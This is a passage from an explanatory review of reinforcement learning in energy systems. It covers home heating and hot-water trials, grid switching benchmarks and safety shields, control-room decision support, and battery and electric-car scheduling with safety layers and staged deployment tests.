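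Suppose the house normally uses 5 kWh in a ten-hour window and the operator asks for 30% less, which leaves 3.5 kWh. After four hours it has used 2 kWh, so it has 1.5 kWh left for the remaining six hours, an average of 0.25 kW. The filter allows somewhat more than this average when the room is cool or electricity is cheap. With a tolerance of 40%, it would cut a request for 0.6 kW to 0.35 kW. The tolerance shrinks towards the end of the window so that the total meets the 3.5 kWh target.

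The filter does not protect the room temperature, however, and can refuse heat to a room that is already too cold. Jüni and colleagues tested it on a simulated bedroom, using data from a research building in Switzerland, for one month:

| Controller | Comfort violations (degree-hours) | Electricity (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off thermostat | 97.1 | 134.6 | 40.75 |
| Learned, no grid requests | 75.6 | 68.0 | 21.41 |
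| Learned, with grid requests | 100.6 | 63.7 | 18.07 |
| Learned, with grid requests and filter | 103.6 | 69.0 | 19.42 |

Without the filter, the policy sometimes missed its target, even though the reward penalised this. With the filter, it met every request and still cost less than half as much as the thermostat. Comfort was slightly worse than with the thermostat, although a three-day test had shown it to be 45.5% better. Part of the saving came from keeping the room near the bottom of its comfort range, whereas the thermostat heated it to the top each time.

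The bottom of that range was 23.5 °C, because the room gets so much sun that a normal range would have needed little heating. A shortfall of half a degree is harmless there, but not in a flat held at 18 °C. A home version needs a minimum room temperature that overrides the promise, even if the household pays a penalty or many homes drop out on the same cold evening. Jüni and colleagues suggest that houses may not be suited to such requests in extreme weather.

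### Trials in real homes

The longest trials have controlled hot water. De Somer and colleagues used reinforcement learning in six Dutch homes to heat the hot-water tank when the solar panels were producing electricity. From September 2016 to January 2017, the homes alternated weekly between the learned policy and the ordinary thermostat. Under the learned policy, the share of solar electricity that went into hot water rose from 6% to 17%, and the total share used in the homes rose from 47% to 59%. Each tank had only one temperature sensor, halfway up, so cold water could fill the lower half undetected. The software therefore tracked the litres of hot water drawn, and a backup controller reheated the tank when the estimated stored heat ran out.

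*Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero* (Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues, 2018) reports that controlling similar tanks in 32 Dutch homes cut the energy used for hot water by about 20% without loss of comfort. The controller began with no information about the tank or the occupants. It saved energy by reheating closer to the time of use and when the outdoor air was warmer, and it treated any plan that would leave users with water below 45 °C as unacceptable. The estimated saving is 200 kWh a year per home, or €60 at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Smart Water Heater Control* (2023) also reports cost savings from an electric water heater whose controller was not trained before installation.

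There is less evidence on room heating and cooling. Before their own trial, Mulayim and colleagues found only four published residential tests of reinforcement learning, lasting 43 days in total. Three lasted five days or less. The fourth ran for 30 days in a unit of the Swiss research building, with reported savings of 26 to 32%. In *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (2025), Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues recommend testing for at least a week, preferably a month, with a measured baseline in the same building. They judged that 71% of the residential and commercial field demonstrations they reviewed used methods that could give unreliable savings estimates. The reliable residential tests cut costs by 16% on average, but that figure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because most of the field research covers predictive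 control.

The Madrid controller comes closest to a documented commercial product. Five of the seven people who wrote the study work for Georg Fischer, whose Uponor control system runs the floor circuits. They call the controller commercial but don't say that households can buy it, and they describe commercial controllers of this kind as "virtually non-existent". Kazmi's and De Somer's teams both included staff of Enervalis, a Belgian energy software company, but their papers, too, describe trials.

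### Does learning beat a heating curve or predictive control?

In several simulation studies, reinforcement learning outperformed conventional heating control. Zhang and colleagues cite savings of 5 to 12% against a standard heating curve, and Manjavacas and colleagues cite up to 10.5% against a controller that varies the water temperature. These savings depend heavily on how well the conventional controller was set. By the heat-pump formula, a curve that heats the water to 40 °C when 35 °C would be enough uses about 12% more electricity on a day at 0 °C, so lowering the curve would save about as much as learning did in those studies. None of the home trials described here compared learning with a carefully tuned curve.

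Reinforcement learning's best result against predictive control comes from I4B. In the newer house with noisy sensors, CSAC-LB used 28% less electricity than predictive control and met the comfort limits, which the predictive controller failed to do. But the predictive controller used the same comfort weight in both houses, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have needed more tuning.

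Mulayim and colleagues made the only direct comparison of a learned controller and a predictive one in an occupied house, a 1920s building in Indiana with a heat pump and electric backup heating. Both controllers used the same simple model of the house to choose thermostat setpoints every hour, but the learned one also updated its model and comfort weights each night. It ran in early 2025, two winters after the predictive controller and the ordinary thermostat, so the comparison relies on a correction for weather.

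| | Ordinary thermostat | Predictive control | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saved | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, corrected for cooler rooms | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Before correction for indoor temperature, the learned controller saved slightly more than predictive control, mainly because it kept the house colder. After correction, predictive control was slightly ahead. Neither difference is statistically significant. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, once on the second day and twice when the house was at the 18 °C they had asked for. The controller's model also wrongly learned that sunshine cools the house. The controller still worked reasonably well, but such an error could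 matter more in a house with large south-facing windows.

The learned controller needed less work than predictive control. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that another house would take six engineer-days instead of nine, including four in each case for sensors and connections. They say an engineer-day can cost more than $1,000 in the United States, as much as a typical home would save in several years. At that price, neither method pays for itself in an ordinary house. A household can start by lowering the heating curve a degree at a time until the coldest room is only just warm enough, then compare any learned controller it is offered against that setting.

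## Operating a power grid

A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage grid that carries electricity from power plants to cities. RTE does this in France, TenneT in the Netherlands and NESO in Great Britain. Its control-room staff must keep every line below its maximum load, because an overloaded line heats up, sags and may be damaged. They must also keep the voltage close to its nominal value, usually within 5 to 10%, and the frequency close to 50 hertz (60 in North America). Frequency falls when customers use more power than the plants supply. The grid must also be able to lose any one line, transformer or power plant without breaking these limits. Engineers call this requirement the N−1 rule.

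The N−1 rule exists because one failure can cause the next. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, bring 240 MW into a city, so each carries 80 MW. If a storm knocks out one line, the other two carry 120 MW each. Unless someone reduces the flow on them, protection equipment disconnects one after a few minutes to prevent damage. The last line then carries 240 MW and disconnects within seconds, and the city loses its supply. No line was overloaded before the storm, but the grid already violated the N−1 rule. To comply, the operator must limit the imported power to 200 MW and get the other 40 MW from plants in the city, which may cost more.

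Balancing the British transmission system cost £2.5 billion in 2023/24, according to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey of software for rerouting power. The survey estimates that better use of existing switches could save up to £75 million a year.

### What a learned policy could control

Paying one plant to produce more and another to produce less, known as redispatch, is expensive, while rerouting the power costs almost nothing. In a typical substation, switches can connect each line, plant or customer to either of two metal bars, called busbars. Suppose two plants producing 90 and 80 MW share a busbar with two lines, A and B, each with a limit of 100 MW. Line A has half the impedance of line B, so it takes two thirds of the power, 113 MW, and is overloaded. If the operator moves the 80 MW plant and line B to the other busbar, line A carries 90 MW and line B carries 80 MW.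 However, losing line A would then also cut off the 90 MW plant.

Switching is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, counts 55 possible actions at a substation with seven connections and more than 65,000 at some larger ones. Combining changes at several substations multiplies these numbers. Operators therefore rely mainly on arrangements that have worked before, and most research on learned grid control concerns switching. The times in the table are typical and vary between grids.

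| Task | Action | Time available | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Move a connection to the other busbar, or open or close a line | Minutes after an overload, hours when planning the next day | Cutting off part of the grid, or overloading another line and starting a cascade |
| Redispatch | Raise the output of some plants and lower that of others | Minutes to hours, because plants change output slowly | Moving the overload elsewhere, or relieving it too late |
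| Voltage control | Change the voltage setpoints of power plants | Seconds to minutes | High voltage that makes plants disconnect, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025 |
| Emergency load shedding | Disconnect customers | Less than a second to several seconds | Shedding too little and losing the whole grid, or cutting off customers unnecessarily |

### Learning to Run a Power Network

A policy can't learn by trial and error on a live grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that RTE therefore built Grid2Op, a free simulator, and used it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The competitions ran from 2019 to 2023.

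*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition round with over 300 participants. Each entry had to run a simulated grid for a week at a time, making a decision every five minutes. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and change the output of power plants. The simulator disconnected lines that stayed overloaded for too long, and a run ended as soon as any customer lost power. In the "robustness" track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the "adaptability" track, entries had to handle shares of renewable energy that the organisers had not revealed.

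A controller scored −100 points if the grid blacked out immediately, 0 if it kept the grid running as long as a controller that did nothing, and 80 if it completed the week. The other 20 points were for reducing energy losses, and nobody earned any. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, averaging 59.3 and 51.1 points over 24 test weeks. Nine weeks in the robustness track and seven in the adaptability track remained unfinished, mostly those with high winter demand or a lot of renewable energy.

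Baidu's team first cut the list of actions to 1,000. It then trained a neural network partly by evolution, trying random changes to the network's weights and building on those that scored best. The evolutionary step added about ten points.

The winners also relied heavily on ordinary programming. All of the top ten entries in each track simulated actions before choosing one. The leading teams also used hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while no line was close to its limit and reconnecting lost lines as soon as possible. In the adaptability track, a program with no learning, which simulated actions from a list of 200 and applied simple rules, came second with 49.3 points, less than two points behind Baidu. In the robustness track, the best program without learning came fifth with 41.4 points, 18 behind Baidu. Learning therefore seems to have helped most when lines failed unexpectedly,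 although the teams also differed in skill and computing power.

Much of the apparent skill in this task consists of leaving the grid alone. Marchesini and colleagues trained standard algorithms to run a grid with 14 substations for a month, with and without a rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its limit. The rule raised the average survival time of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, from 74% to 99% of the month, and that of DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, from 7% to 86%.

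Simulating an action before taking it would be less reliable on a real grid. In the competition, entries could test an action with the same kind of simulator that then determined the result, although they couldn't foresee demand or line failures. A control room has only a model of its grid, and an exact calculation can be too slow to check many options. According to NESO, a common fast approximation is usually accurate to within 1 or 2%, but its error can reach about 25%. With an error that large, a line that appears to be at 95% of its limit could be at almost 120%.

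### The newest benchmark results

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, August 2026) reports tests of agents on a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. Each test lasted up to 28 days, or 8,064 five-minute steps. The agent that kept the grid running longest adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by searching through possible moves. When a line exceeds 98% of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 continuations and takes the first action of the one that keeps the grid running longest.

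| Agent | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| DQN | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO with redispatch | 20.7% |
| PPO with switching | 40.3% |
| PPO with switching, tuned and combined with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search with its original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search with a reward only for survival | 98.4% |

The original reward fell as line loading rose. The best reward gave one point for every step in which the grid kept running. Zetto and colleagues suggest that more complicated rewards steer the search away from sequences of actions that would save the grid, because these may have to load some lines more heavily for a while.

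A survival rate of 98.4% is still far too low for a real grid. At that rate, the agent lost an average of 127 steps per test. If each failure came halfway through the 28 days, about one test in 32 would end in a blackout. The figures are also each agent's best result during training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the search. With the original reward, a version not guided by a neural network survived 7,220 steps, while the version with a learned policy survived 7,250. Zetto and colleagues conclude that search and physics-based rules may matter more than the learned policy.

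Larger grids are much harder for agents to run. In the tests by Marchesini and colleagues, the best agent kept a grid with 36 substations and random line failures running for only 29% of a month. The best result on a grid with 118 substations was 28%. Real operators manage hundreds or thousands of substations. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, also found that agents struggle when an opponent disconnects lines.

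Marchesini and colleagues also tried constrained training with a Lagrangian multiplier on the small grid. One constraint allowed no loss of supply, and another limited the total number of line overloads. The constrained agents ran the grid poorly and had more severe overloads than the unconstrained ones, perhaps because the constraints made the task too difficult to learn. The benchmark doesn't fully test the N−1 rule, since surviving a few random failures doesn't prove that the grid would survive the loss of any single component.

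### A shield for the grid

The April 2026 study *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* tested whether a safety shield could make up for such weaknesses. The policy could disconnect one line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulated the next step. If any line exceeded 98% of its limit in the simulation, the shield replaced the action with doing nothing. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy proposed changes to the grid's layout, and a lower layer checked and carried them out.

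The main test used the small grid and disconnected a line at the start of each run. The table gives averages over 20 runs of up to 200 steps (about 17 hours).

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 121% | – |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The ordinary policy overloaded lines, and the grid usually collapsed early. The shield blocked many of the policy's harmful actions but could only replace them with doing nothing. If losing a line has already overloaded others, doing nothing leaves them overloaded. In the example of the city with three lines, such a shield could stop the policy from disconnecting another line but couldn't start the local plants to supply the missing 40 MW.

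The study concludes that a grid controller needs both hierarchy and a shield, but its results on a larger grid don't support this. The ordinary policy survived all 200 steps there without a shield, and its highest line loading averaged 88%. The hierarchical policy without a shield also survived, but its loading came closer to the limit, at 98%.

The study also lacks an important baseline, a controller that always does nothing. On a grid with the same number of substations, Zetto and colleagues found that such a controller lasted 847 steps on average, though their tests did not start with a line failure. In this study, every action except doing nothing disconnects a line, so the hierarchical policy may have succeeded mainly by acting rarely. The paper also still contains a note to replace its placeholder charts, which suggests it is an unfinished draft. Its results justify testing the design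 further, but not using it on a real grid.

### What control rooms use

The best-known pilot began with Grid Mind, a system that Diao, Wang and colleagues described in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It chose voltage setpoints for power plants and performed well on a simulated grid with 14 nodes. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) reports that the agent had learned just two sets of setpoints that worked in every scenario. A fixed setting might have done as well, so the experiment is weak evidence that the task needed learning.

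The work then moved to the control centre of the power company in Jiangsu, a province in eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype installed there that exchanges data with the energy management system every five minutes and calculates its setpoints in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence for its performance comes from simulations based on snapshots of the real grid, and the paper doesn't show that power plants carried out its commands automatically.

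In *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (2020), Zhou, Wang and colleagues used 10,433 of these snapshots, taken between January and March 2020, each with a voltage or line-loading problem. They trained one policy with SAC and another by imitation. For the imitation policy, they tried random setpoints in the simulator, recorded those that solved a problem, and trained a network to copy them. The reinforcement learning policy failed in 22 of 1,000 test cases and the imitation policy in 21. Some of these cases may have had no solution, since random search also failed in 13 of them after up to 1,000 attempts each. Imitation needed less training and no reward, so reinforcement learning had no clear advantage.

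A newer Chinese pilot seems to go further. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning in Xinchang County. According to the report, when solar output surged on 12 June 2026, the system itself ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five 10 and 35 kV lines operated, which ended a reverse flow of power. The lines are part of a local network, where a mistake would affect far fewer people than on a national grid. Xinhua also reports that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% in a year, but weather and new solar panels could account for part of that. The report doesn't describe the system's safety checks or say whether an operator could cancel a command.

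TenneT's GridOptions uses optimisation instead of reinforcement learning, but its use in the control room is better documented. It covers nine substations in a congested part of the Dutch 110 kV grid (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). Every evening, it calculates how several switching plans would affect the next day's line loads, including after the loss of any one component. Its plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. The first version used a fixed shortlist of plans, updated about once a month, because operators would have struggled to understand a new set every day.

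Operators make all the decisions and arrange the switching themselves. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who use it. They completed the tasks, some with help, and rated their trust in AI tools at 69 out of 100. The test included no bad recommendations, so it can't show whether the operators would notice one.

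NESO found that 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States used software to choose switching actions, mostly for planning ahead. Only a handful of operators had begun using machine learning for this, and they were at an early stage. None of the tools could automatically manage line loads, voltage and stability together at scale. In France, the software company La Javaness, one of the 2023 competition winners, writes in *The Evolution of Grid Operations* that it is turning a prototype from an RTE challenge into an assistant for dispatchers. The prototype learned by imitating expert operators.

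### Advice or automatic action

Operators have practical reasons for keeping a person in charge. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for critical infrastructure, states that people remain accountable for decisions in control rooms. That is hard if they can't reconstruct how a decision was made. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what an AI system had read or done, or why. NESO also says that operators have more information about the situation than the software does, and that learned methods are fragile when the network changes. For example, an operator might know that a maintenance crew needs a line to stay off, while the software has no record of the work.

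The opposing argument is that some events are too fast for people to handle. AI4REALNET acknowledges that conventional control-room tools can be too slow for some real-time decisions, such as choosing a new switching arrangement. A talk at a September 2026 conference of LF Energy, an open-source energy foundation, presented reinforcement learning as a way to find switching actions immediately after a failure, but still described the software as decision support. If a line will disconnect in ten minutes, a recommendation within a second leaves an operator most of that time to check it.

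Frequency control happens too fast for a person to approve each action. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested policies on operating data from the East China grid. The policies calculated new generator outputs in under 20 milliseconds. Three of them solved every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases. Catching those overloads in time would have required a separate automatic check.

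The Jiangsu prototype exchanged data only every five minutes, so its response could be slow even though it calculated quickly. Automatic protection, by contrast, measures the grid continuously and follows fixed rules that engineers can test in advance.

A learned policy could prepare responses to sudden failures in advance. In the city with three lines, it might propose that local plants supply an extra 40 MW if any line fails. The operator could check and approve this plan, and simple automatic equipment could carry it out if a line failed. The plan would work only if the plants could raise their output before another line disconnected, and the operator would have to approve a new plan whenever demand or the grid's layout changed.

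## Scheduling batteries, electric cars and flexible demand

For electricity customers, energy management means deciding when to charge, heat, store or sell as prices and weather change. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at night and 30 cents in the evening. A household with a 90% efficient battery can buy 1 kWh at night for 10 cents and use 0.9 kWh in the evening, instead of buying it then for 27 cents. It can also run a heat pump and charge an electric car in the cheap hours, as long as the rooms stay warm and the car is ready in the morning.

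### One site as a decision process

Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, simulated a large site with a wind turbine, solar panels, a battery, a heat pump, a heat store, a gas boiler and an engine that produces both heat and electricity. For a house with only solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and a heat store, their description reduces to this:

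| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| State | Heat and electricity demand, solar output, electricity price, charge in the battery, heat in the store, hour and weekday |
| Actions, every 15 minutes | Battery power, heat pump output, flow into or out of the heat store |
| Reward | Minus the energy cost, minus a weight times the gap between heat supplied and heat needed, minus a penalty for unsafe commands |
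| Hard limits | Power range of each machine, capacity of the battery and store, heat supply close to demand |

A real house also has a limit on its grid connection:

$$P_{\text{grid}} = P_{\text{load}} + P_{\text{heat pump}} + P_{\text{battery}} - P_{\text{solar}} \leq P_{\max}$$

where $P_{\text{battery}}$ is positive when the battery charges. Suppose the limit is 9.2 kW, the appliances use 2 kW, the heat pump uses 3 kW and the panels produce 1 kW. The battery can then charge at up to 5.2 kW. If someone plugs in a car that charges at 7.4 kW, the total reaches 11.4 kW even with the battery idle. Either the car has to charge more slowly or the battery has to supply 2.2 kW.

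### What the safety layer needs to know

The simulated site could draw any missing electricity from the grid but had no outside source of heat, so the safety layer checked the heat balance. This required the current heat demand and a model of how much heat each machine delivers for a given command, but no price forecast. The 2022 study trained these models on past records and allowed a mismatch of up to 15% of demand. If a command failed the check, either the policy chose again or a simple rule took over, running the engine first and then the boiler to supply any remaining heat.

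In *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning* (2023), Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues combined projection with the fallback rule. Their layer replaces a command with the nearest safe one if the change is small and otherwise uses the rule, because a command far from any safe one is probably a poor starting point. The table shows the results after 15 simulated years of training in the first study and 10 in the second. The score combines energy cost and heat mismatch. The unshielded policy is set to 100%, and higher scores are better.

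| Safety layer | Score, 2022 | Heat mismatch, 2022 | Score, 2023 | Heat mismatch, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.0% | 100% | 22.3% |
| Policy chooses again | 98.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Fallback rule | 102.9% | 10.1% | 102.8% | 9.9% |
| Nearest safe command | 104.0% | 10.4% | 103.4% | 6.1% |
| Nearest safe command or fallback rule | – | – | 103.2% | 6.2% |
| The same, with constraints that improve | – | – | 104.9% | 6.5% |
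| Fallback rule alone, no learning | – | – | 97.2% | 6.3% |

The layers cut the mismatch by roughly half or more, and most of them also improved the score. They helped most before training, when the unshielded policy chose at random and its mismatch was 146% of demand, mostly because it produced far too much heat. With a layer, the untrained policies in the 2023 study stayed between 7 and 8%. About five percentage points of the 2023 figures arise because the simulation left out the low-level controls that would correct small errors. The fallback rule alone did nearly as well as the unshielded policy, so comparisons should always include it.

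To improve the constraints, the 2023 study added a learned correction to the equations for the heat pump and the heat store, which had the largest errors:

$$c(s,a) = \bar{c}(s,a) + \hat{c}(s,a)$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the engineer's equation and $\hat{c}$ is a neural network's estimate of the error in that equation. The software retrained the networks weekly in the first month and monthly after that. Over two simulated years, the average error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% of the output range for the heat pump (from about 36 to 11 kW) and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the heat store.

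These more accurate constraints improved the score but not the heat balance. Ceusters and colleagues explain that producing heat costs money, so the policy moves towards the limit and exploits any remaining error in the layer's model. The less accurate layer wrongly rejected more commands, and the resulting penalties made the policy more cautious. Reducing violations therefore requires a safety margin even as the model improves. A layer that learns from site data can also learn from a faulty sensor, as the chiller networks could.

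### Wear and heat in a battery

Every charge and discharge ages a battery slightly. *Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts the cost of this wear, calculated as the lost share of the battery's purchase value.

If a 10 kWh battery costs €6,000 and a full cycle uses up 0.02% of its useful life, each cycle causes €1.20 of wear. At the prices above, a cycle saves €1.70, so it is worth running. At prices of 15 and 25 cents, it would save only 75 cents, so the battery should stay idle.

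A price on wear doesn't protect against overheating, which is rare and can start a fire. Doubling the charging power makes a battery produce heat about four times as fast, because heating rises roughly with the square of the current. The battery's management system measures cell temperatures and must be able to reduce the power or disconnect the battery whatever the policy commands. It should also report how much power it currently allows, so the safety layer doesn't rely on power the battery can't deliver.

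### A car that has to leave at seven

Suppose a car with a 60 kWh battery arrives at 22:00 half full and must be 80% full by 07:00. It needs 18 kWh, which takes 2 hours 34 minutes at 7.4 kW if 5% of the energy is lost. The time to spare, called laxity in *Reinforcement Learning-based Approach for Vehicle-to-Building Charging with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), is 6 hours 26 minutes. A policy can delay charging to wait for cheap electricity, but once the laxity runs out, the charger has to run at full power.

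Waiting until the last minute to charge leaves no room for faults, so Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, made forced charging start earlier, by a margin that grew from three minutes to four hours depending on how much charge was missing. For this car the margin is 74 minutes, so forced charging would start at about 03:12 if the car had not charged before then. The rule still depends on the driver entering the right departure time.

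Limiting the average shortfall or its probability is a weaker requirement than ruling shortfalls out. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) allows a 10% probability of violating its car-charging budget. If applied to each day, that limit would allow violations on about 36 days a year, so the controller also has a guard that keeps the target charge reachable.

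A controller can cut costs and still leave electric cars undercharged. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a free simulator for groups of buildings and compares several rule-based controllers over a year. One that responded to sunshine, prices and peaks cut costs by 22% compared with ordinary operation, but cars left with less than the minimum charge in 6.2% of 2,757 departures, or about 170. A simpler rule saved 15% and met the minimum every time.

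### Sites without a grid connection

An isolated site loses power when its battery is empty because it can't buy electricity from the grid. If a clinic needs 5 kW for essential equipment and a generator repair takes six hours, the battery must always keep at least 30 kWh of usable energy in reserve. This reserve adds a small daily cost and is rarely needed, so a policy trained to minimize average cost may use it up. The safety layer should block any discharge below the reserve until an emergency begins.

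Ceusters and colleagues note that an energy imbalance on an isolated site can cause power or heat outages. Both of their simulation studies tested only for heat outages, since they assumed an unlimited electricity connection. After training, the unshielded policy in the 2022 study supplied too little heat.

### Two hundred homes and one cheap hour

Suppose 200 homes share a transformer rated at 630 kW, which already carries 250 kW at two in the morning. If every home's controller shifts 3 kW of demand to that hour because electricity is cheap, the load rises by 600 kW to 850 kW, 35% above the transformer's rating. Each home is within its own connection limit, so no home's safety layer would block the command.

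A policy that trains in one simulated home learns that its actions don't affect the price or the transformer. This is almost true when one home uses it, but 200 homes running the same policy do affect both. If the supplier raises the price for the hour when they all charge, they may all move to the next cheapest hour. Random delays of up to an hour don't solve the problem either, because if each car charges for an hour, all 200 are still charging when the last one starts.

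Spreading the same energy over six hours would add only 100 kW. The network operator could also send each home a temporary limit. The transformer has 380 kW to spare, or 1.9 kW per home, and each home's safety layer can enforce that limit as an action constraint.

Controllers that don't use learning can also raise peak demand. In simulations by Fonseca and colleagues, a simpler price-following rule raised a 17-member community's peak from 104.7 to 121.4 kW. Hourly data can hide much higher peaks. One synthetic year of demand peaked at 97 kW in hourly averages, 188 kW in 15-minute averages and 282 kW in the original 15-second data.

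*Learning a Local Trading Strategy* (Ju and Crozier, 2024) found that learned control of large batteries next to solar farms varied more between sites than rule-based control did, which could reduce sudden jumps in supply. Identical copies of one policy in similar homes might not vary as much.

### Coordinating homes in CityLearn

Mohammadi, Kramer and Nagy (2026) used CityLearn to test whether 25 homes with heat pumps, solar panels and batteries could keep their combined demand constant (*Coordination Architecture Shapes Continuous Demand Response Outcomes in Building Districts*). They trained the learned policies on January data and tested them on February data in a cold climate.

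| Controller | Average bias | Hourly error | Time outside 20–24 °C | Degree-hours outside, per home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 42% | 75% | 14% | 27 |
| Central predictive control | 9% | 57% | 25% | 106 |
| Homes learning separately | 25% | 61% | 18% | 47 |
| Homes trained together | 38% | 72% | 19% | 126 |
| Predictive control for batteries, learning for heating | 5% | 57% | 17% | 103 |

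Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the combined controller gives the best balance. Its low bias overstates how closely it follows the target, because hours above and below the target cancel out. If the target is 100 kW and the homes draw 150 kW in one hour and 50 kW in the next, the bias is zero, but the transformer still has to carry 150 kW. The combined controller's hourly error was no better than that of predictive control alone. It also caused almost as many degree-hours of discomfort as predictive control, nearly four per home per day, while the fixed rules caused about one.

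The predictive controller also had perfect forecasts, which no real district has. Still, the ranking is consistent with the results of the 2022 CityLearn Challenge, which had more than 600 participants. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, all the top solutions combined methods, and reinforcement learning alone did worse.

### Trials with real equipment

From April to June 2024, Ruddick and colleagues tested the 2023 layer, without the learned corrections, on copies of four household electrical circuits in Brussels. The batteries, solar panels and meters were real, while electric heaters simulated the appliances and the car. Four controllers rotated among the circuits daily, and the safety layer checked all their commands every five seconds.

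| Controller | Electricity cost, 48 days | Energy above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | €171.7 | 408 Wh |
| Decision tree tuned in simulation | €171.7 | 27 Wh |
| Predictive control | €172.8 | 296 Wh |
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 594 Wh |

The learned policy had only 12 days in each house and was still exploring, so its cost doesn't show what it could achieve after longer training. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that learning would cost about €334 per house if the policy improved steadily and matched predictive control after two years. Part of the policy's extra cost came from setting a fixed battery power for 15 minutes at a time, so a house could import and export electricity within the same quarter-hour. They suggest setting a target for grid power instead and letting the battery follow it.

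The main breaker of one house blew because the team had written the power limit in kilowatts. A breaker responds to current, which also depends on reactive power, power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. With the reactive power in this installation, a connection rated at 9.2 kVA could supply only about 8.7 kW. The team corrected the constraint halfway through the trial.

The batteries also had discharge limits that the team could not find in any manufacturer's documentation. Two stopped discharging at 5% charge. Once a third had stopped below 10%, it would not discharge again until it had recharged above that level. The layer's model still included the power that these batteries were not supplying, so houses exceeded the grid limit, sometimes without triggering a correction. A designer should therefore test each battery across its full charge range before relying on the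 layer.

Ruddick and colleagues also cite three trials in buildings. Touzani and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, then used it to control a battery, heating and cooling in a Californian test building for three weeks, cutting costs by up to 39.6%. Gokhale and colleagues coordinated eight homes for four weeks, with a conventional controller that overrode commands likely to make rooms uncomfortable. The trial by Naug and colleagues ran for a year in a university building, but it controlled heating setpoints, not batteries or car charging.

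Transport and Energy's *AI managed EV charging could save 650 on bills* (2025) reports a 12-month household trial in which all charging moved to off-peak hours and more than half of the households never overrode the controls. The trial shows that people accept automatic charging, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning works, because "AI-managed" can also mean forecasting with ordinary optimisation. The off-peak result also doesn't show whether charging was spread evenly over those hours.

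On this evidence, a household with solar panels and a battery has no reason yet to choose a learned controller over simple rules that include a charging deadline and a grid limit. A large site with several heat sources may gain more, but the evidence for that comes from simulations.

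## Testing the controller before it takes over

A learned controller should gain control in stages and have to pass a test at each stage to continue. The table gives a possible sequence for a policy that sets the heating-water temperature in a block of flats, where rooms should stay at 19 °C or above. The numbers are examples. Designers should set their own before testing starts, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever the policy achieved.

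| Stage | Move on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Checks against physics | Every listed change moves the predictions in the right direction | Hotter water or more sunshine lowers the predicted room temperature |
| Estimate from old logs | The policy does at least as well as the old controller across the whole 95% interval, based on at least 100 comparable days | The logs contain few or none of the actions the policy prefers |
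| Closed-loop simulation | A search through cold spells, sensor faults and lost data finds no cold room that the old controller would have prevented | The search finds such a case, until the designers fix the cause and search again |
| Formal verification | The proof covers the conditions in the building's records | Measurements contradict one of the proof's assumptions |
| Shadow mode | Engineers can explain every large disagreement with the old controller over a month that includes cold days | Inputs are missing, outdated or outside the training range |
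| Limited authority | Rooms are no colder than under the old controller, and the fallback works in every drill | A command takes a room below 17 °C, or the fallback fails once |
| Full authority | Violations stay within the agreed budget for a whole heating season | Any earlier stop condition occurs, or someone replaces major equipment |

### Checks against physics

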